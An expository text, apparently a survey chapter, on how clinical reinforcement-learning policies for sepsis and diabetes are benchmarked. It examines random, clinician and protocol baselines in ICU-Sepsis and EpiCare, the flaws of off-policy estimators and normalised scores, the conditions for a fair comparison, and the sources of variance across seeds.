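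An exactly computed optimal policy is optimal only for the simulator, including its errors. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, measured how far such an optimum can be from the true one, using the sepsis simulator of Oberst and Sontag, whose probabilities are known. They simulated hospital records from it, built a table from those records as if the true probabilities were unknown, and computed the best policy for the table. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for discharge, the true optimum was 0.437. In five of six set-ups, the table's optimum was higher, between 0.443 and 0.478. In the sixth, it was only 0.345, because the simulated doctors rarely gave vasopressors even when these would have helped, so the table lacked some of the best treatments.

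### Why random choice matches the clinicians in ICU-Sepsis

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built the best-known table of this kind from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. They cut each stay into four-hour blocks, described the patient in each block by 47 features, and used a clustering program to group similar blocks into states. After removing some states and adding three to mark the end of an episode, they had 716. The 25 treatments are again five fluid levels combined with five vasopressor levels. Survival, judged at 90 days, earns 1 and everything else earns 0, with no discounting, so a policy's value is the probability that a patient survives under it.

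The random policy and the estimated clinician policy, which chooses each treatment as often as the doctors did in the same state, both had a value of 0.78. The optimal policy, computed by value iteration, had a value of 0.88. In the records, 77% of patients survived.

The tie between random choice and the clinicians follows from how the table handles rare treatments.

1. **Rare treatments drop out.** Choudhary and colleagues estimated the effect of a treatment in a state only if doctors had given it there more than 20 times. They call such treatments admissible. According to Alif and colleagues, only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of living state and treatment pass, or about three treatments per state. Since doctors seldom make reckless choices, most reckless choices disappear at this step.

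2. **The table replaces every inadmissible treatment with an average.** A policy may still select one of the other 22 or so treatments, but the patient then responds as if the policy had drawn one of the admissible treatments at random. This keeps the simulator compatible with software that expects every treatment to be available in every state.

3. **Random choice becomes a choice among the doctors' usual treatments.** In a state with k admissible treatments, the random policy picks a given one directly with probability 1/25. It picks an inadmissible treatment with probability (25 − k)/25, and the average then gives the same admissible treatment a share of 1/k. The total is

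   1/25 + (25 − k)/25 × 1/k = 1/k

When three treatments are admissible, each has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. Patients never receive the harmful or unusual doses that a truly random policy would give.

4. **The clinician policy draws from almost the same short list.** It differs from the random policy mainly in how often it uses each treatment. That would help only if the doctors' favourite treatments in a state led to better results than their less common ones, and in the table they barely do. To three decimal places, the values are 0.782 and 0.780.

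Clustering probably contributes to the tie as well. A real doctor chooses a dose for one patient, using details that the table's states leave out. The estimated clinician policy draws a dose at random in the proportions recorded for the whole group, so the match between patient and dose is lost. The tie is therefore weak evidence about real doctors, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing medical conclusions from the simulator. The table also reproduces the records only in part. Episodes under the clinician policy last 9.2 steps on average, against 13.3 in the data.

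The software offers another rule, under which any inadmissible treatment kills the patient. Alif and colleagues found that the random policy's value then falls from 0.780 to 0.008, because it selects at least one inadmissible treatment in 98.9% of episodes. The clinicians' value falls to 0.416, because they also give at least one of these uncommon treatments in 47.6% of episodes. The optimal value stays at 0.875 because it can be reached without one. Choudhary and colleagues reject this rule as artificial, arguing that learning curves would mostly show how fast a program learns to avoid inadmissible treatments.

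Neither rule comes from data, and Alif and colleagues propose reporting both. The death rule gives the lowest value a policy could have, whatever the missing effects are. The averaging rule gives the highest value if rare treatments are no better than the usual ones, which the records can't confirm. Without that assumption, the random policy could be worth as much as 0.997 and the clinicians' policy 0.892, so no policy, not even the optimum, is certain to beat either. A value of 0.997 would require rare treatments to save nearly everyone. No doctor would believe that, but there is too little data on treatments that doctors seldom give to rule it out.

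In the Oberst and Sontag simulator, Alif and colleagues could compare the rankings with the true ones. Among the pairs of policies that their ranges could not separate, the averaging rule ordered 60.5% wrongly and the death rule 15.7%. Rare treatments are mostly harmful in that simulator. In randomly generated test problems where rare treatments were beneficial by design, the averaging rule ranked policies better than the death rule.

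### The normalised score

Researchers often combine the lower and upper references in one number:

normalised score = (J − J_random) / (J_best − J_random)

J is the value of the policy under test. A policy that does as well as random scores 0, and the best achievable policy scores 1. Choudhary and colleagues trained five standard learning methods in ICU-Sepsis for 500,000 episodes each and averaged the results over 1,000 training seeds. The learned policies reached survival rates of 0.79 to 0.86. PPO, one of the two best, scores (0.86 − 0.78)/(0.88 − 0.78) = 0.8. Sarsa, the weakest, scores 0.1, and the clinicians score 0.

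Choudhary and colleagues also built a variant of the simulator that accepts treatments given more than 5 times in a state, rather than more than 20. The table gives survival rates in both versions and the normalised scores calculated from them.

| Policy | Survival, threshold 20 | Normalised | Survival, threshold 5 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.78 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Estimated clinician | 0.78 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
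| Sarsa | 0.79 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| SAC | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Q-learning | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| PPO | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Optimal | 0.88 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |

The variant, where PPO looks nearly perfect, is the less believable simulator. Its optimal policy saves 96% of patients, compared with 77% in the records, and keeps them in care for 24.8 steps on average, nearly twice as long as in the data. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the learned policies exploit rare treatments that happened to go well for a few patients. To test this, they removed admissible treatments at random, 32 times at each level of removal, and measured the policies again. Returns varied more between repetitions in the variant, as they would if policies there depended on a few such treatments. A normalised score can't show this dependence, because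 the same treatments raise both the policy's value and the optimum it is divided by.

The scaled score also hides how many more patients survive. PPO's 0.8 in ICU-Sepsis means about eight more survivors per hundred patients than random choice. In a simulator where the best policy saved only one more patient per hundred than random choice, the same score would mean less than one. Rounding also matters when the range is narrow. The gap between random and best in ICU-Sepsis is 0.095, so an error of 0.005 in a survival rate moves the score by about 0.05. Even with the more precise reference rates of 0.7801 for random and 0.8751 for best, a reported survival rate of 0.86 could mean a score anywhere from 0.79 to 0.89.

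A policy can do worse than random choice, which scores 0. Gross used a program that checks every possible policy against the table and found that the worst one saves 63.3% of patients, a normalised score of about −1.5. Random choice in ICU-Sepsis is therefore closer to the best policy than to the worst.

The zero point also depends on how gaps are handled. Alif and colleagues tested BCQ restricted to admissible treatments, and its policy had the same value (0.8034) and the same simulated survival under both rules. Its normalised score is 0.25 under the averaging rule but 0.92 under the death rule, where the random policy's value is almost zero.

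A high score does not show that a policy chooses for good reasons. Gross trained a policy that reached the optimum of 0.8751, a normalised score of 1. In 93.4% of states, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours influenced its choice more than any other feature. Gross suspects that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the condition of the patient's organs, a strategy that could fail outside this table.

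The five methods in the table above could also practise on hundreds of thousands of simulated patients, which would not be possible with real patients in a hospital. Alif and colleagues report results for policies that learned only from 10,000 simulated clinician episodes. Under the averaging rule, these policies reached between 0.777 and 0.803, or about −0.04 to 0.25 on the normalised scale.

### When naive policies beat the doctors

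Luo and colleagues used naive baselines to test methods for scoring policies from past records. They compared ten policies on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III: five naive baselines, one policy that imitates doctors and four from reinforcement learning. They evaluated each policy across nine measures, three reward designs, 13 patient groups and five seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

One reward was the negative of NEWS2, an early-warning score that hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients, with an extra penalty for death, so values closer to zero are better. The clinicians' actual return was −4.39. Under weighted importance sampling, a common off-policy evaluation method, the random policy scored −3.84 and the frequency-weighted policy −3.78. Both scored better than the clinicians, and the frequency-weighted policy scored best of all ten.

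The formula explains how this can happen. The estimate is a weighted average of the patients' recorded returns G, with the weight

w = product over all steps of π(a | s) / π_D(a | s)

Here π is the probability that the new policy would give the treatment the patient received, and π_D is the estimated probability that the doctors would give it. The random policy gives every treatment a probability of 0.04. Suppose one patient received usual treatments for ten steps, each with an estimated probability of 0.4. Each step multiplies the weight by 0.1, so the final weight is 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose a second patient received unusual treatments for ten steps, each with an estimated probability of 0.01. Each step multiplies the weight by 4, so the final weight is about a million, roughly 10¹⁶ times the first patient's. If the second patient did well, the random policy looks excellent. Luo and colleagues also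 found that their model of the doctors' choices made larger errors where it predicted small probabilities, which have the most effect on the weights.

Results for a second reward suggest that an estimate may depend on very few patients. This reward gives 100 for survival and −100 for death, multiplied by 0.99 for every four-hour step before the end. The no-drug policy, the alternating policy and two of the learned policies all scored exactly 84.29, against 61.54 for the clinicians. That score equals 100 × 0.99¹⁷, the return of a patient who survives with 18 steps on record, the full 72 hours that the data cover. An average over patients with mixed outcomes would be lower, as the clinicians' is. So almost all of the weight must have gone to survivors with full-length records, and perhaps to a single one. The estimate for the no-drug policy gives most weight to patients who received no drugs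 throughout, and they were probably well enough not to need any.

A result like this is much stronger evidence against the estimator than for leaving sepsis untreated. Medical knowledge makes it very unlikely that random dosing is really better than intensive-care doctors, and the estimates are unstable, as one would expect if the scoring method were wrong. When Luo and colleagues resampled the records 100 times and averaged the results, the random policy's NEWS2 score fell to −4.40, level with the doctors' score. With the survival reward, the random policy scored 86.8 over all test patients but −94.09 in one group whose risk scores were falling, where the clinicians scored 67.49. No real treatment strategy would do so well overall and so badly among patients who were getting better.

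Other estimators did no better. The doubly robust method combines importance weights with a model that predicts returns, and each is meant to correct the other's errors. With the NEWS2 reward, it placed all ten policies between −0.14 and −1.55, far above the doctors' −4.39. The policy that gave everyone the maximum dose came second, at −0.19. Luo and colleagues also recalibrated their model of the doctors' choices. This moved the random policy just below the doctors, to −4.47, but the frequency-weighted policy stayed at −3.78.

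The same doubt extends to the learned policies. A deep Q-network scored −3.79 under weighted importance sampling, which on its own would look like a clear gain over the doctors, but the frequency-weighted policy did just as well and uses no information about the patient. Comparison with random treatment can only expose a bad estimator. An estimator that correctly ranks random treatment below the doctors may still rank two sensible policies in the wrong order.

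Recent studies differ in whether they test a random policy. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) trains policies on 5,000 sepsis patients and includes one that chooses at random among nine treatments, to help interpret the scores from simulated rollouts. Nine treatments leave fewer rarely tried combinations than 25, so the random policy's score there should depend less on invented outcomes. *Learning from the Unseen* includes policies that always and never treat, but no random one. *EHR-MPC* warns that weighted importance sampling varies widely when a policy departs from what doctors did. A random policy departs about as far as a policy can, so its estimates should vary the most.

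## Turning clinical protocols into baselines

A learned policy that outperforms random treatment could still be worse than ordinary care. Researchers therefore also compare learned policies with an "expert", but they use the word for four different things, and outperforming each supports a different claim. The expert may be a programmed version of a written clinical protocol, the control algorithm of a medical device, a reconstruction of clinicians' habits from hospital records, or an idealised clinician invented for a fictional disease.

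### A written protocol as code

People with type 1 diabetes usually take a dose of fast-acting insulin, called a bolus, with each meal. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared a learned advisor with the standard formula for this dose:

dose = carbohydrate / ratio + (glucose − target) / sensitivity − insulin still active

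The ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The sensitivity is how far one unit lowers blood glucose, in mg/dL. Suppose a person is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate and has a ratio of 10, a glucose reading of 200, a target of 110, a sensitivity of 45 and 1.5 units still active from an earlier dose. Then

dose = 60/10 + (200 − 110)/45 − 1.5 = 6 + 2 − 1.5 = 6.5 units

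The first term covers the meal, the second corrects the high reading, and the third avoids correcting the same high reading twice. A person who left out the third term would take 8 units, and the extra 1.5 units would lower glucose by about another 68 mg/dL, to a dangerously low level of about 42 instead of 110.

Anyone who programs this rule has to settle details that the formula leaves open. For the insulin still active, Zhu and colleagues give a simple version that shrinks the last dose in a straight line to zero:

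insulin still active = last dose × max(0, 1 − time since last dose / duration of action)

If insulin acts for four hours, 1.5 units of a 3-unit dose taken two hours ago are still active. If the programmer sets the duration to six hours, 2 units are still active, and the recommended dose in the example falls to 6. The programmer must also choose a ratio and a sensitivity for every simulated patient, and decide what happens when the formula gives a negative number. Two teams can therefore code the same protocol and get baselines of different strength.

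A win over this kind of baseline shows that the learned policy did better than the protocol, as coded, on the simulated patients in the test. This is useful to know because people use the rule. But many of them treat its answer as a starting point and, for example, take a smaller dose before exercise. The test doesn't compare the policy with what they do.

### A controller built for devices

An automated insulin pump adjusts the dose every few minutes, using readings from a glucose sensor. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, used a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller as their benchmark because commercial devices widely rely on this kind of algorithm. At each step it computes the gap e between measured glucose and the target, and sets

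dose = K_P · e + K_I · (sum of past gaps) + K_D · (change in e since the last step)

A PID controller calculates the insulin dose from three terms. The first responds to how high glucose is now. The second grows when glucose has stayed above the target for a long time, which suggests that the patient needs more insulin overall. The third raises the dose when glucose is climbing and cuts it when glucose is falling. The developer sets the target and the constant that scales each term. Because the controller reacts only after glucose has moved, and insulin acts with a delay, it can respond late to a meal and then leave too much insulin in the body.

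OpenAPS, which DiabAgent's language model was tested against, is also a control algorithm for pumps but follows different rules. Beating either kind of controller matters to a developer who wants to replace the software in a pump. It provides little evidence of how a model compares with doctors, who don't adjust pumps every few minutes.

### Clinicians reconstructed from records

Doctors treating sepsis adjust fluids and vasopressors largely by judgment, so researchers often estimate a clinician policy from hospital records instead of coding a protocol. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), a survey, describes a well-known example. The study grouped similar patients into states using 48 variables and estimated how patients moved between states from 80% of its MIMIC-III data. It then computed the policy with the best expected 90-day survival and compared it with the clinicians' policy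 by off-policy evaluation, in which the learned policy scored higher. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the learned policy's recommendations, but those patients may have been easier to treat, so the mortality result is weaker support for the policy than it seems.

A policy estimated from clinicians' records can perform much worse than the clinicians themselves. In ICU-Sepsis, the estimated policy did no better than random choice. EpiCare lets researchers measure this gap because the simulated clinician that produced the records can also treat new patients. On the first of the eight diseases, this clinician's average return was 47.8 on the benchmark's 100-point scale. Hargrave and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate its decisions (behaviour cloning), and the network averaged 41.5. A learned policy that scored 45 would therefore do better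 than the network but still worse than the clinician. The network probably fell short because it received only the symptoms and the last treatment, while the clinician keeps a running estimate of how well each treatment has worked for the patient.

A behaviour-cloning baseline, which copies clinicians' recorded decisions, is still worth including. Luo and colleagues criticise the field for leaving out supervised-learning baselines, of which behaviour cloning is the usual example. A learned policy that can't beat an imitation of its training data has gained nothing from training on rewards. But beating this baseline shows only that the policy improves on clinicians' average habits, as far as the recorded variables capture them.

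### EpiCare's invented clinician

Hargrave and colleagues designed EpiCare's diseases so that each treatment, by default, targets one or two of the sixteen hidden states, which it cures with a probability between 80% and 100%. No treatment works well for patients in general, so a policy does well only if it can identify the patient's state or try treatments in quick succession.

The standard-of-care policy, as Hargrave and colleagues call their clinician, takes the second route:

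1. When a new patient arrives, the policy gives each treatment an estimate equal to its true average reward across all patients.
2. It rules out any treatment that would worsen a symptom already at 0.9 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, since an extreme symptom causes an adverse event.
3. It gives the remaining treatment with the highest estimate.
4. It updates that treatment's estimate from the patient's response: new estimate = old estimate + 0.8 × (reward − old estimate).

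Suppose treatment A averages 5 points and treatment B averages 3. The policy tries A first. If A fails and the step scores −8, A's estimate drops to 5 + 0.8 × (−8 − 5) = −5.4, so the policy moves on to B. In practice, the policy starts with the treatment that works best on average and tries the next best when one fails.

The factor of 0.8 reflects an assumption that a patient's hidden state persists to some degree between visits. If the state changed completely at random, one failure would not help predict the result of the next attempt, and the best plan would be to repeat the treatment with the highest average outcome. If the state never changed, a failed treatment would probably fail again. Hargrave and colleagues point out that real clinicians switch drugs after a failure, which makes sense only if the state persists to some degree. They tested a range of values on 100 generated diseases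 and chose 0.8 because it gave the highest remission rate. They chose the symptom limit in the same way, to reduce adverse events without significantly worsening average outcomes.

The policy has two advantages over a real clinician. It starts with the exact average effect of every treatment, which no medical literature provides, and it applies its rule without mistakes. It is weaker in that it uses symptoms only as a safety check, while real doctors constantly infer a patient's condition from the pattern of symptoms, and it never tries a treatment just to learn from the response. Hargrave and colleagues defend this last choice on ethical grounds, since a doctor who experimented like this would in effect be enrolling the patient in a trial without consent.

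The hidden-state policy, EpiCare's upper reference, uses the patient's true state to choose the treatment with the highest expected reward for the next step. It doesn't plan ahead, so it isn't strictly the best achievable policy, but planning adds little because every state has at least one effective treatment.

The learned policies trained on data from a simulated trial, which chose each patient's treatment at random at every step but made the treatment with the highest average reward eight times as likely as the one with the lowest. Hargrave and colleagues trained each method four times per disease and tested every trained policy on 1,000 new patients. The table shows averages over the eight diseases for five of the seven methods.

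| Policy | Average return | Remission | Courses until remission | Adverse events per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.1 | 47% | 4.0 | 55 |
| Behaviour cloning | 18.5 | 59% | 3.7 | 45 |
| Standard of care | 39.3 | 72% | 3.4 | 31 |
| TD3+BC | 52.3 | 80% | 2.9 | 31 |
| IQL | 72.5 | 91% | 2.4 | 22 |
| DQN | 75.2 | 94% | 2.7 | 25 |
| CQL | 78.0 | 95% | 2.4 | 20 |
| Hidden state | 95.2 | 100% | 1.1 | 2 |

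Conservative Q-learning (CQL) did best of the learned policies, beating the standard-of-care policy on all eight diseases by 32 to 43 points. Like DQN, it estimates the long-run value of each treatment, but it lowers its estimates for treatments that are rare in the data. Behaviour cloning did poorly here because it was imitating a randomised trial rather than a clinician.

Hargrave and colleagues interpret a win over the standard of care as clear evidence that a policy can tell hidden states apart. They are right, because their invented clinician, unlike the learned policies, can't diagnose from symptoms. The 39-point gap between this clinician and CQL is therefore mostly the value of diagnosis in this simulator. Real clinicians already have part of that value, but nobody has measured how much.

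The safety result needs a similar correction, because patients who recover sooner have fewer courses in which something can go wrong. CQL caused 20 adverse events per 10,000 patients against 31 for the standard of care, and Hargrave and colleagues treat a lower rate per patient as a sign that a policy selects safe treatments. Under the standard of care, 72% of patients recovered after 3.4 courses on average and the rest went through nearly all eight, which comes to about 4.7 courses per patient. The same calculation for CQL gives 2.7. Per 10,000 courses, the standard of care caused about 6.6 adverse events and CQL about 7.5. CQL's patients had fewer adverse events because they recovered faster, and its individual treatment choices were no safer than the clinician's.

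### The effect of training data in EpiCare

These results depend on very large training sets. DQN was the first method to overtake the standard of care, at 2,048 patients. With that many patients, it averaged 52.9 on the first disease, against 47.8 for the standard of care. CQL, which did best with the full data, averaged 38.1, IQL 25.5 and TD3+BC 15.4. DQN was also the method that fell below random choice with fewer than 256 patients, probably because it has no protection against overestimating treatments that appear only a few times in the data, so a lucky result in a small dataset can distort its choices.

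Most real trials of this design enrol hundreds of patients, and even the largest would have been just big enough for only one of the four methods to beat the standard-of-care policy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned policies, though, because the standard-of-care policy uses the exact average effects however small the dataset is, while real clinicians have to estimate them from trials of limited size. A clinician who had to estimate the sixteen averages from 256 patients would start many patients on the wrong treatment.

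Hargrave and colleagues also trained the methods on records of patients treated under the standard-of-care policy. These records are closer to what a hospital could supply, because clinicians choose the treatments they think best, with little random variation. They did this only for the first disease, where random choice scores 8.3 and the standard of care scores 47.8.

| Method | Trained on trial data | Trained on standard-of-care data |
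|---|---|---|
| CQL | 79.4 | 54.3 |
| TD3+BC | 71.3 | 49.5 |
| IQL | 76.5 | 42.6 |
| Behaviour cloning | 24.4 | 41.5 |
| DQN | 77.0 | −59.6 |

Only CQL and TD3+BC still beat the clinician whose records they learned from, and CQL's lead shrank from about 32 points to 6.5. DQN fell far below random choice. The clinician rarely gives some treatments, so the records contain almost no evidence against them, and DQN can keep overestimating their value. Behaviour cloning improved because it now had a competent policy to imitate. A hospital that trains a policy on its own records should therefore expect a much smaller advantage than the headline result, and with DQN it could get a dangerous policy.

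In a final variation, Hargrave and colleagues let patients with the same hidden state respond differently to the same treatment. CQL's average return fell from 77.4 to 60.5. They give no figure for the standard of care, so it isn't clear whether CQL's lead shrank or the task just became harder for both.

### How later studies use the benchmark

The EpiCare data are public. The *EpiCare Dataset README* on Hugging Face lists 64 files from the simulated trial and the standard-of-care policy, divided into training and test sets. Two studies from 2025 show how much a study's findings depend on which of these data it uses and which baseline it reports.

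In *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of patients needed to learn a treatment policy. Their method looks for two patients whose conditions were similar at some point, then joins the early part of one patient's treatment to the later part of the other's. If no two patients are similar enough, a generative model fills in a short path between two patients' conditions. The learning method then trains on both the real and the joined records.

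The extra records raised CQL's average only slightly with the full dataset, from 54.4 to 58.1, but much more with 1,024 patients, from 15.8 to 40.1. At that smaller size, the standard of care averaged 29.9, and CQL with the joined records beat it on all eight diseases. IQL and DQN improved by similar amounts. If the result holds up, a learned policy needs at most half as many patients to overtake the invented clinician as Hargrave and colleagues found.

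Shin and colleagues use a scale on which remission earns 64 points instead of 100. Even after conversion, their standard of care scores 46.7, compared with 39.3 in the original paper, so their scores are comparable only with each other. They also state that surpassing the standard of care implies a clinically meaningful improvement. This claim goes well beyond what the baseline can support, because the clinician is a four-step rule for invented diseases.

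Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, used the standard-of-care data. They wanted a single policy that a user can make more cautious or more ambitious by requesting a particular return. Their program generates several candidate treatments, estimates the return each would lead to, and selects the one whose estimate is closest to the requested return. Compared with behaviour cloning, the policy achieved a 22% higher return with 52% fewer adverse events at a moderate setting, and a 65% higher return with 40% fewer adverse events at an ambitious setting.

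Pei and colleagues measure these gains against a copy of the clinician made by behaviour cloning. On the first disease in the original paper, the copy scored 41.5 and the clinician 47.8. A policy 22% better than the copy would score about 50.6, only three points above the clinician. A policy 65% better would score about 68, still clearly above the clinician. Pei and colleagues describe the experiment as a simulation and not evidence about clinical use, but a reader who mistook the copy for the clinician would overestimate the moderate policy's advantage several times over.

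### Conditions for a fair match

A coded expert can perform worse than an AI policy because its rule is worse or because the test put it at a disadvantage. Seven conditions help rule out the second explanation.

The AI policy and the baseline should receive the same observations. The standard bolus formula uses one glucose reading, while Zhu and colleagues' advisor receives a series of past readings, so it can tell whether glucose is rising or falling. The advisor raised time in range from 74.1% to 80.9% in ten virtual adults and from 54.9% to 61.6% in ten virtual adolescents. Some of this gain may come from the extra readings rather than from better use of the information both had. Running the advisor with a single reading would separate the two effects.

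The learned policy and the protocol should choose among the same actions. If the learned policy can use treatments that the protocol can't, a win may show only that the extra treatments are useful. Zhu and colleagues handled this well. Their advisor doses on the same occasions as the formula, and it can only multiply each of the formula's three terms by a number between 0.2 and 2. If it sets all three to 1, it gives exactly the standard dose. In the example above, it could recommend anything from zero to 15.7 units where the formula gives 6.5.

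The decision interval should also match. In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025), the learned controller could give a small bolus every three minutes, subject to a short waiting period, while one competitor combined a constant background dose with boluses at four daily meals. The mismatch can also come from the simulator. Many sepsis simulators move in four-hour steps. If a protocol tells the nurse to raise the vasopressor dose as soon as blood pressure drops, the coded version may leave the pressure low for up to four hours, and any resulting harm will count against the protocol.

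Researchers should tune the expert as carefully as the learned policy. Emerson and colleagues give unusually clear evidence of how much this matters, because they ran the PID controller with several glucose targets. They scored each policy on three virtual patients, using a standard measure of the danger from high and low glucose. Scores closer to zero are better, and the last column shows how the learned policy changed the risk.

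| Glucose target (mg/dL) | PID controller (thousands) | Learned policy (thousands) | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −34.5 | −33.4 | −3% |
| 120 | −28.4 | −22.8 | −20% |
| 140 | −23.3 | −17.6 | −25% |
| Default | −20.7 | −20.7 | 0% |
| 160 | −18.1 | −18.8 | +4% |
| 180 | −25.2 | −22.9 | −9% |
| 200 | −35.9 | −34.2 | −5% |

A study that tested only a target of 120 would have reported a 20% reduction in risk from the learned policy. At the default setting the two policies have about the same risk, and at 160 the PID controller has the lower risk. With each policy at its best setting, the learned policy's risk is about 3% lower. Emerson and colleagues report a 15% reduction across common treatment goals, but for each goal, such as more time in range, they chose the PID target that best met it and accepted the higher risk that came with it. The learned policy is more convenient, since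 patients can describe the result they want without knowing which setting produces it. But the table is weak evidence that it controls glucose better than a well-adjusted PID controller.

Liu and colleagues' study shows what can happen when nobody adjusts the baselines. Their meal-bolus rule kept virtual adults in range only 15% of the time, with an average glucose of 212 mg/dL and no time below 70, so the patients were clearly getting too little insulin. The same kind of rule achieved 74.1% in adults in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different meals and settings, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Liu and colleagues' PID controller gave too much insulin. It aimed for 120 mg/dL but averaged 98.5 and left patients below 70 for 21.8% of the time. The learned controller kept patients in range 83.75% of the time and below 70 for 8.8%, which looks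 excellent against these two baselines but would look less impressive against a well-adjusted one.

Tuning can favour the learned policy in subtler ways. Hargrave and colleagues decided how long to train each method by checking when its score in the simulator peaked. A hospital couldn't do this without trying partly trained policies on patients. But Hargrave and colleagues also tuned the two settings of their clinician baseline on 100 diseases, which is more careful tuning than most studies do for a baseline.

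The same safety limits should apply to both policies. Liu and colleagues' controller reduces a dose if it forecasts that the patient's glucose will fall too low, and it has fixed limits on the insulin active in the body and on doses late at night. Liu and colleagues describe none of these protections for the PID controller. The difference in low glucose could therefore come entirely from the safety limits, which could be added to a PID controller without any learning.

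Another problem is that their test on an unfamiliar patient is reported with the wrong PID result. They trained the controller on two virtual adults, tested it on a third, and reported 88.9% time in range against 75.1% for PID. According to their own table, however, 75.1% is the PID result for one of the two training patients, and PID achieved 89.25% on the third patient. The two controllers therefore achieved about the same time in range, and the learned controller's advantage is less time below 70 (3.8% instead of 10.0%).

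A study should apply a protocol only to the patients it was written for. Suppose a child has a ratio of 20 and a sensitivity of 90. With the meal and readings from the earlier example, the formula gives 3 + 1 − 1.5 = 2.5 units. With the adult's settings it gives 6.5, and the extra 4 units would be enough to lower the child's glucose by 360 mg/dL. A study that used adult settings for everyone would record severe lows among children and count avoiding them as an advantage of the learned policy.

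The last condition is the hardest to meet, since clinicians are free to depart from a protocol and a program isn't.

### Rigid rules and flexible clinicians

A doctor may reduce a dose because a patient looks frail, or skip a protocol step that makes no sense for that patient. Guidelines usually expect such adjustments. A coded protocol makes no exceptions, so it will sometimes harm a simulated patient in a way that an attentive doctor would not. This problem affects all the coded baselines above, and it's a good reason to distrust any claim that a policy outperforms doctors because it outperformed a protocol in a simulator.

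Researchers usually reply that a coded rule can be reproduced. Anyone can run it on the same simulated patients and get the same decisions, check each decision against the text of the protocol, and change a single threshold to see whether the learned policy still does better. The checks on Emerson et al. and Liu et al. were possible only because their baselines had known settings and published results. A panel of doctors would be more realistic, but its members might decide differently on another day, and they couldn't treat thousands of simulated patients every time a developer changed the policy.

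Reproducibility lets others check a result, but it doesn't make the rule as good as the clinicians who depart from it. Researchers can narrow the gap between the rule and clinicians by coding the most common departures and reporting results with and without them. EpiCare's clinician already includes one, the ban on treatments that would worsen a severe symptom. An estimated clinician policy includes departures automatically because they are in the records, but it doesn't preserve which patients they were made for, as in ICU-Sepsis.

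The coded rule can also make clinicians look better than they are. It never miscounts the carbohydrate in a meal or forgets a dose, and EpiCare's version starts with perfect knowledge of average treatment effects. We can't know in general whether these advantages matter more than the rule's rigidity. The rigidity probably matters less in a simulator than in a hospital, because departing from the rule helps only if the simulated patient has the problem that calls for it. The UVA/Padova model doesn't simulate exercise, so a clinician who would cut the dose before a run gains nothing there over one who follows the formula.

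## Repeated runs and the sources of variation

A coded protocol always gives the same dose for the same readings, but its average score changes from one test to the next because each test draws different patients. A learned policy's score also varies because training it again usually produces a different policy. To know how precisely they have measured the difference between their average scores, researchers have to identify each step that involves chance and repeat it.

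### Where chance enters

The environment seed fixes the simulated disease. In EpiCare, as Pei and colleagues describe, each environment seed produces a different pattern of movement between hidden states, different symptoms and different treatment effects. The training seed fixes how one training run unfolds, for example the network's starting weights. The patients drawn for the test also differ in their parameters or starting condition. Chance affects each episode too, since a drug that cures 80% of patients in some state may or may not cure a particular patient. Language-model agents usually choose their words by sampling from a probability distribution, so they may order different treatments for the same patient on two runs.

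| Source of chance | Learned policy | Coded protocol | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated disease | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training run | Yes | No | No, if its weights stay fixed |
| Patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Events within the episode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling of the policy's output | Only if it picks treatments by chance | No | Yes, at most settings |

Running a protocol five times on the same patients with the same chance events gives the same result each time. Measuring how much its results vary requires new patients and new diseases, but no retraining.

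Papers often report a number of "seeds" without making clear which source of variation the seeds represent. A seed in EpiCare can stand for a disease, whereas the five seeds in DTR-Bench are training runs. ICU-Sepsis averages over 1,000 training seeds but has a single table of probabilities, so its results can't show how the ranking of methods would change with a different table.

### The variance of an average difference

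Suppose researchers compare a learned policy with a protocol on E diseases. They train the learned policy K times on each disease and test every trained policy on N episodes. The average difference in return then has the variance

s_env²/E + s_train²/(EK) + s_episode²/(EKN)

Here s_env is the standard deviation, across diseases, of the true difference between the policies. The other two terms cover variation between training runs on one disease (s_train) and between episodes of one trained policy (s_episode). The square root of the sum is the standard error, roughly how far the measured average tends to be from the value that endless repetition would give.

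Take invented values of 10 points for s_env, 5 for s_train and 60 for s_episode. With eight diseases, four training runs on each and 1,000 episodes per run, the variance is

100/8 + 25/32 + 3,600/32,000 = 12.5 + 0.78 + 0.11 = 13.39

and the standard error is about 3.66 points. Single episodes vary far more than anything else, but there are 32,000 of them, so their variation nearly averages out. Running ten times as many episodes lowers the standard error only to about 3.65. Doubling the training runs lowers it to 3.60, and doubling the diseases lowers it to 2.59. A researcher who treated the 32,000 episodes as independent evidence would calculate 60/√32,000, or 0.34, which is about eleven times too small.

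s_env depends on which two policies are being compared. A severe disease that lowers both policies' scores by 20 points doesn't change the difference between them. In EpiCare's published averages, CQL beat the standard of care by 32 to 43 points on all eight diseases, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4. TD3+BC beat it by 13 points on average but trailed it by 24 on the third disease. One value 37 points below the average of eight implies a standard deviation of at least 15, so the 13-point lead has a standard error of at least 5.

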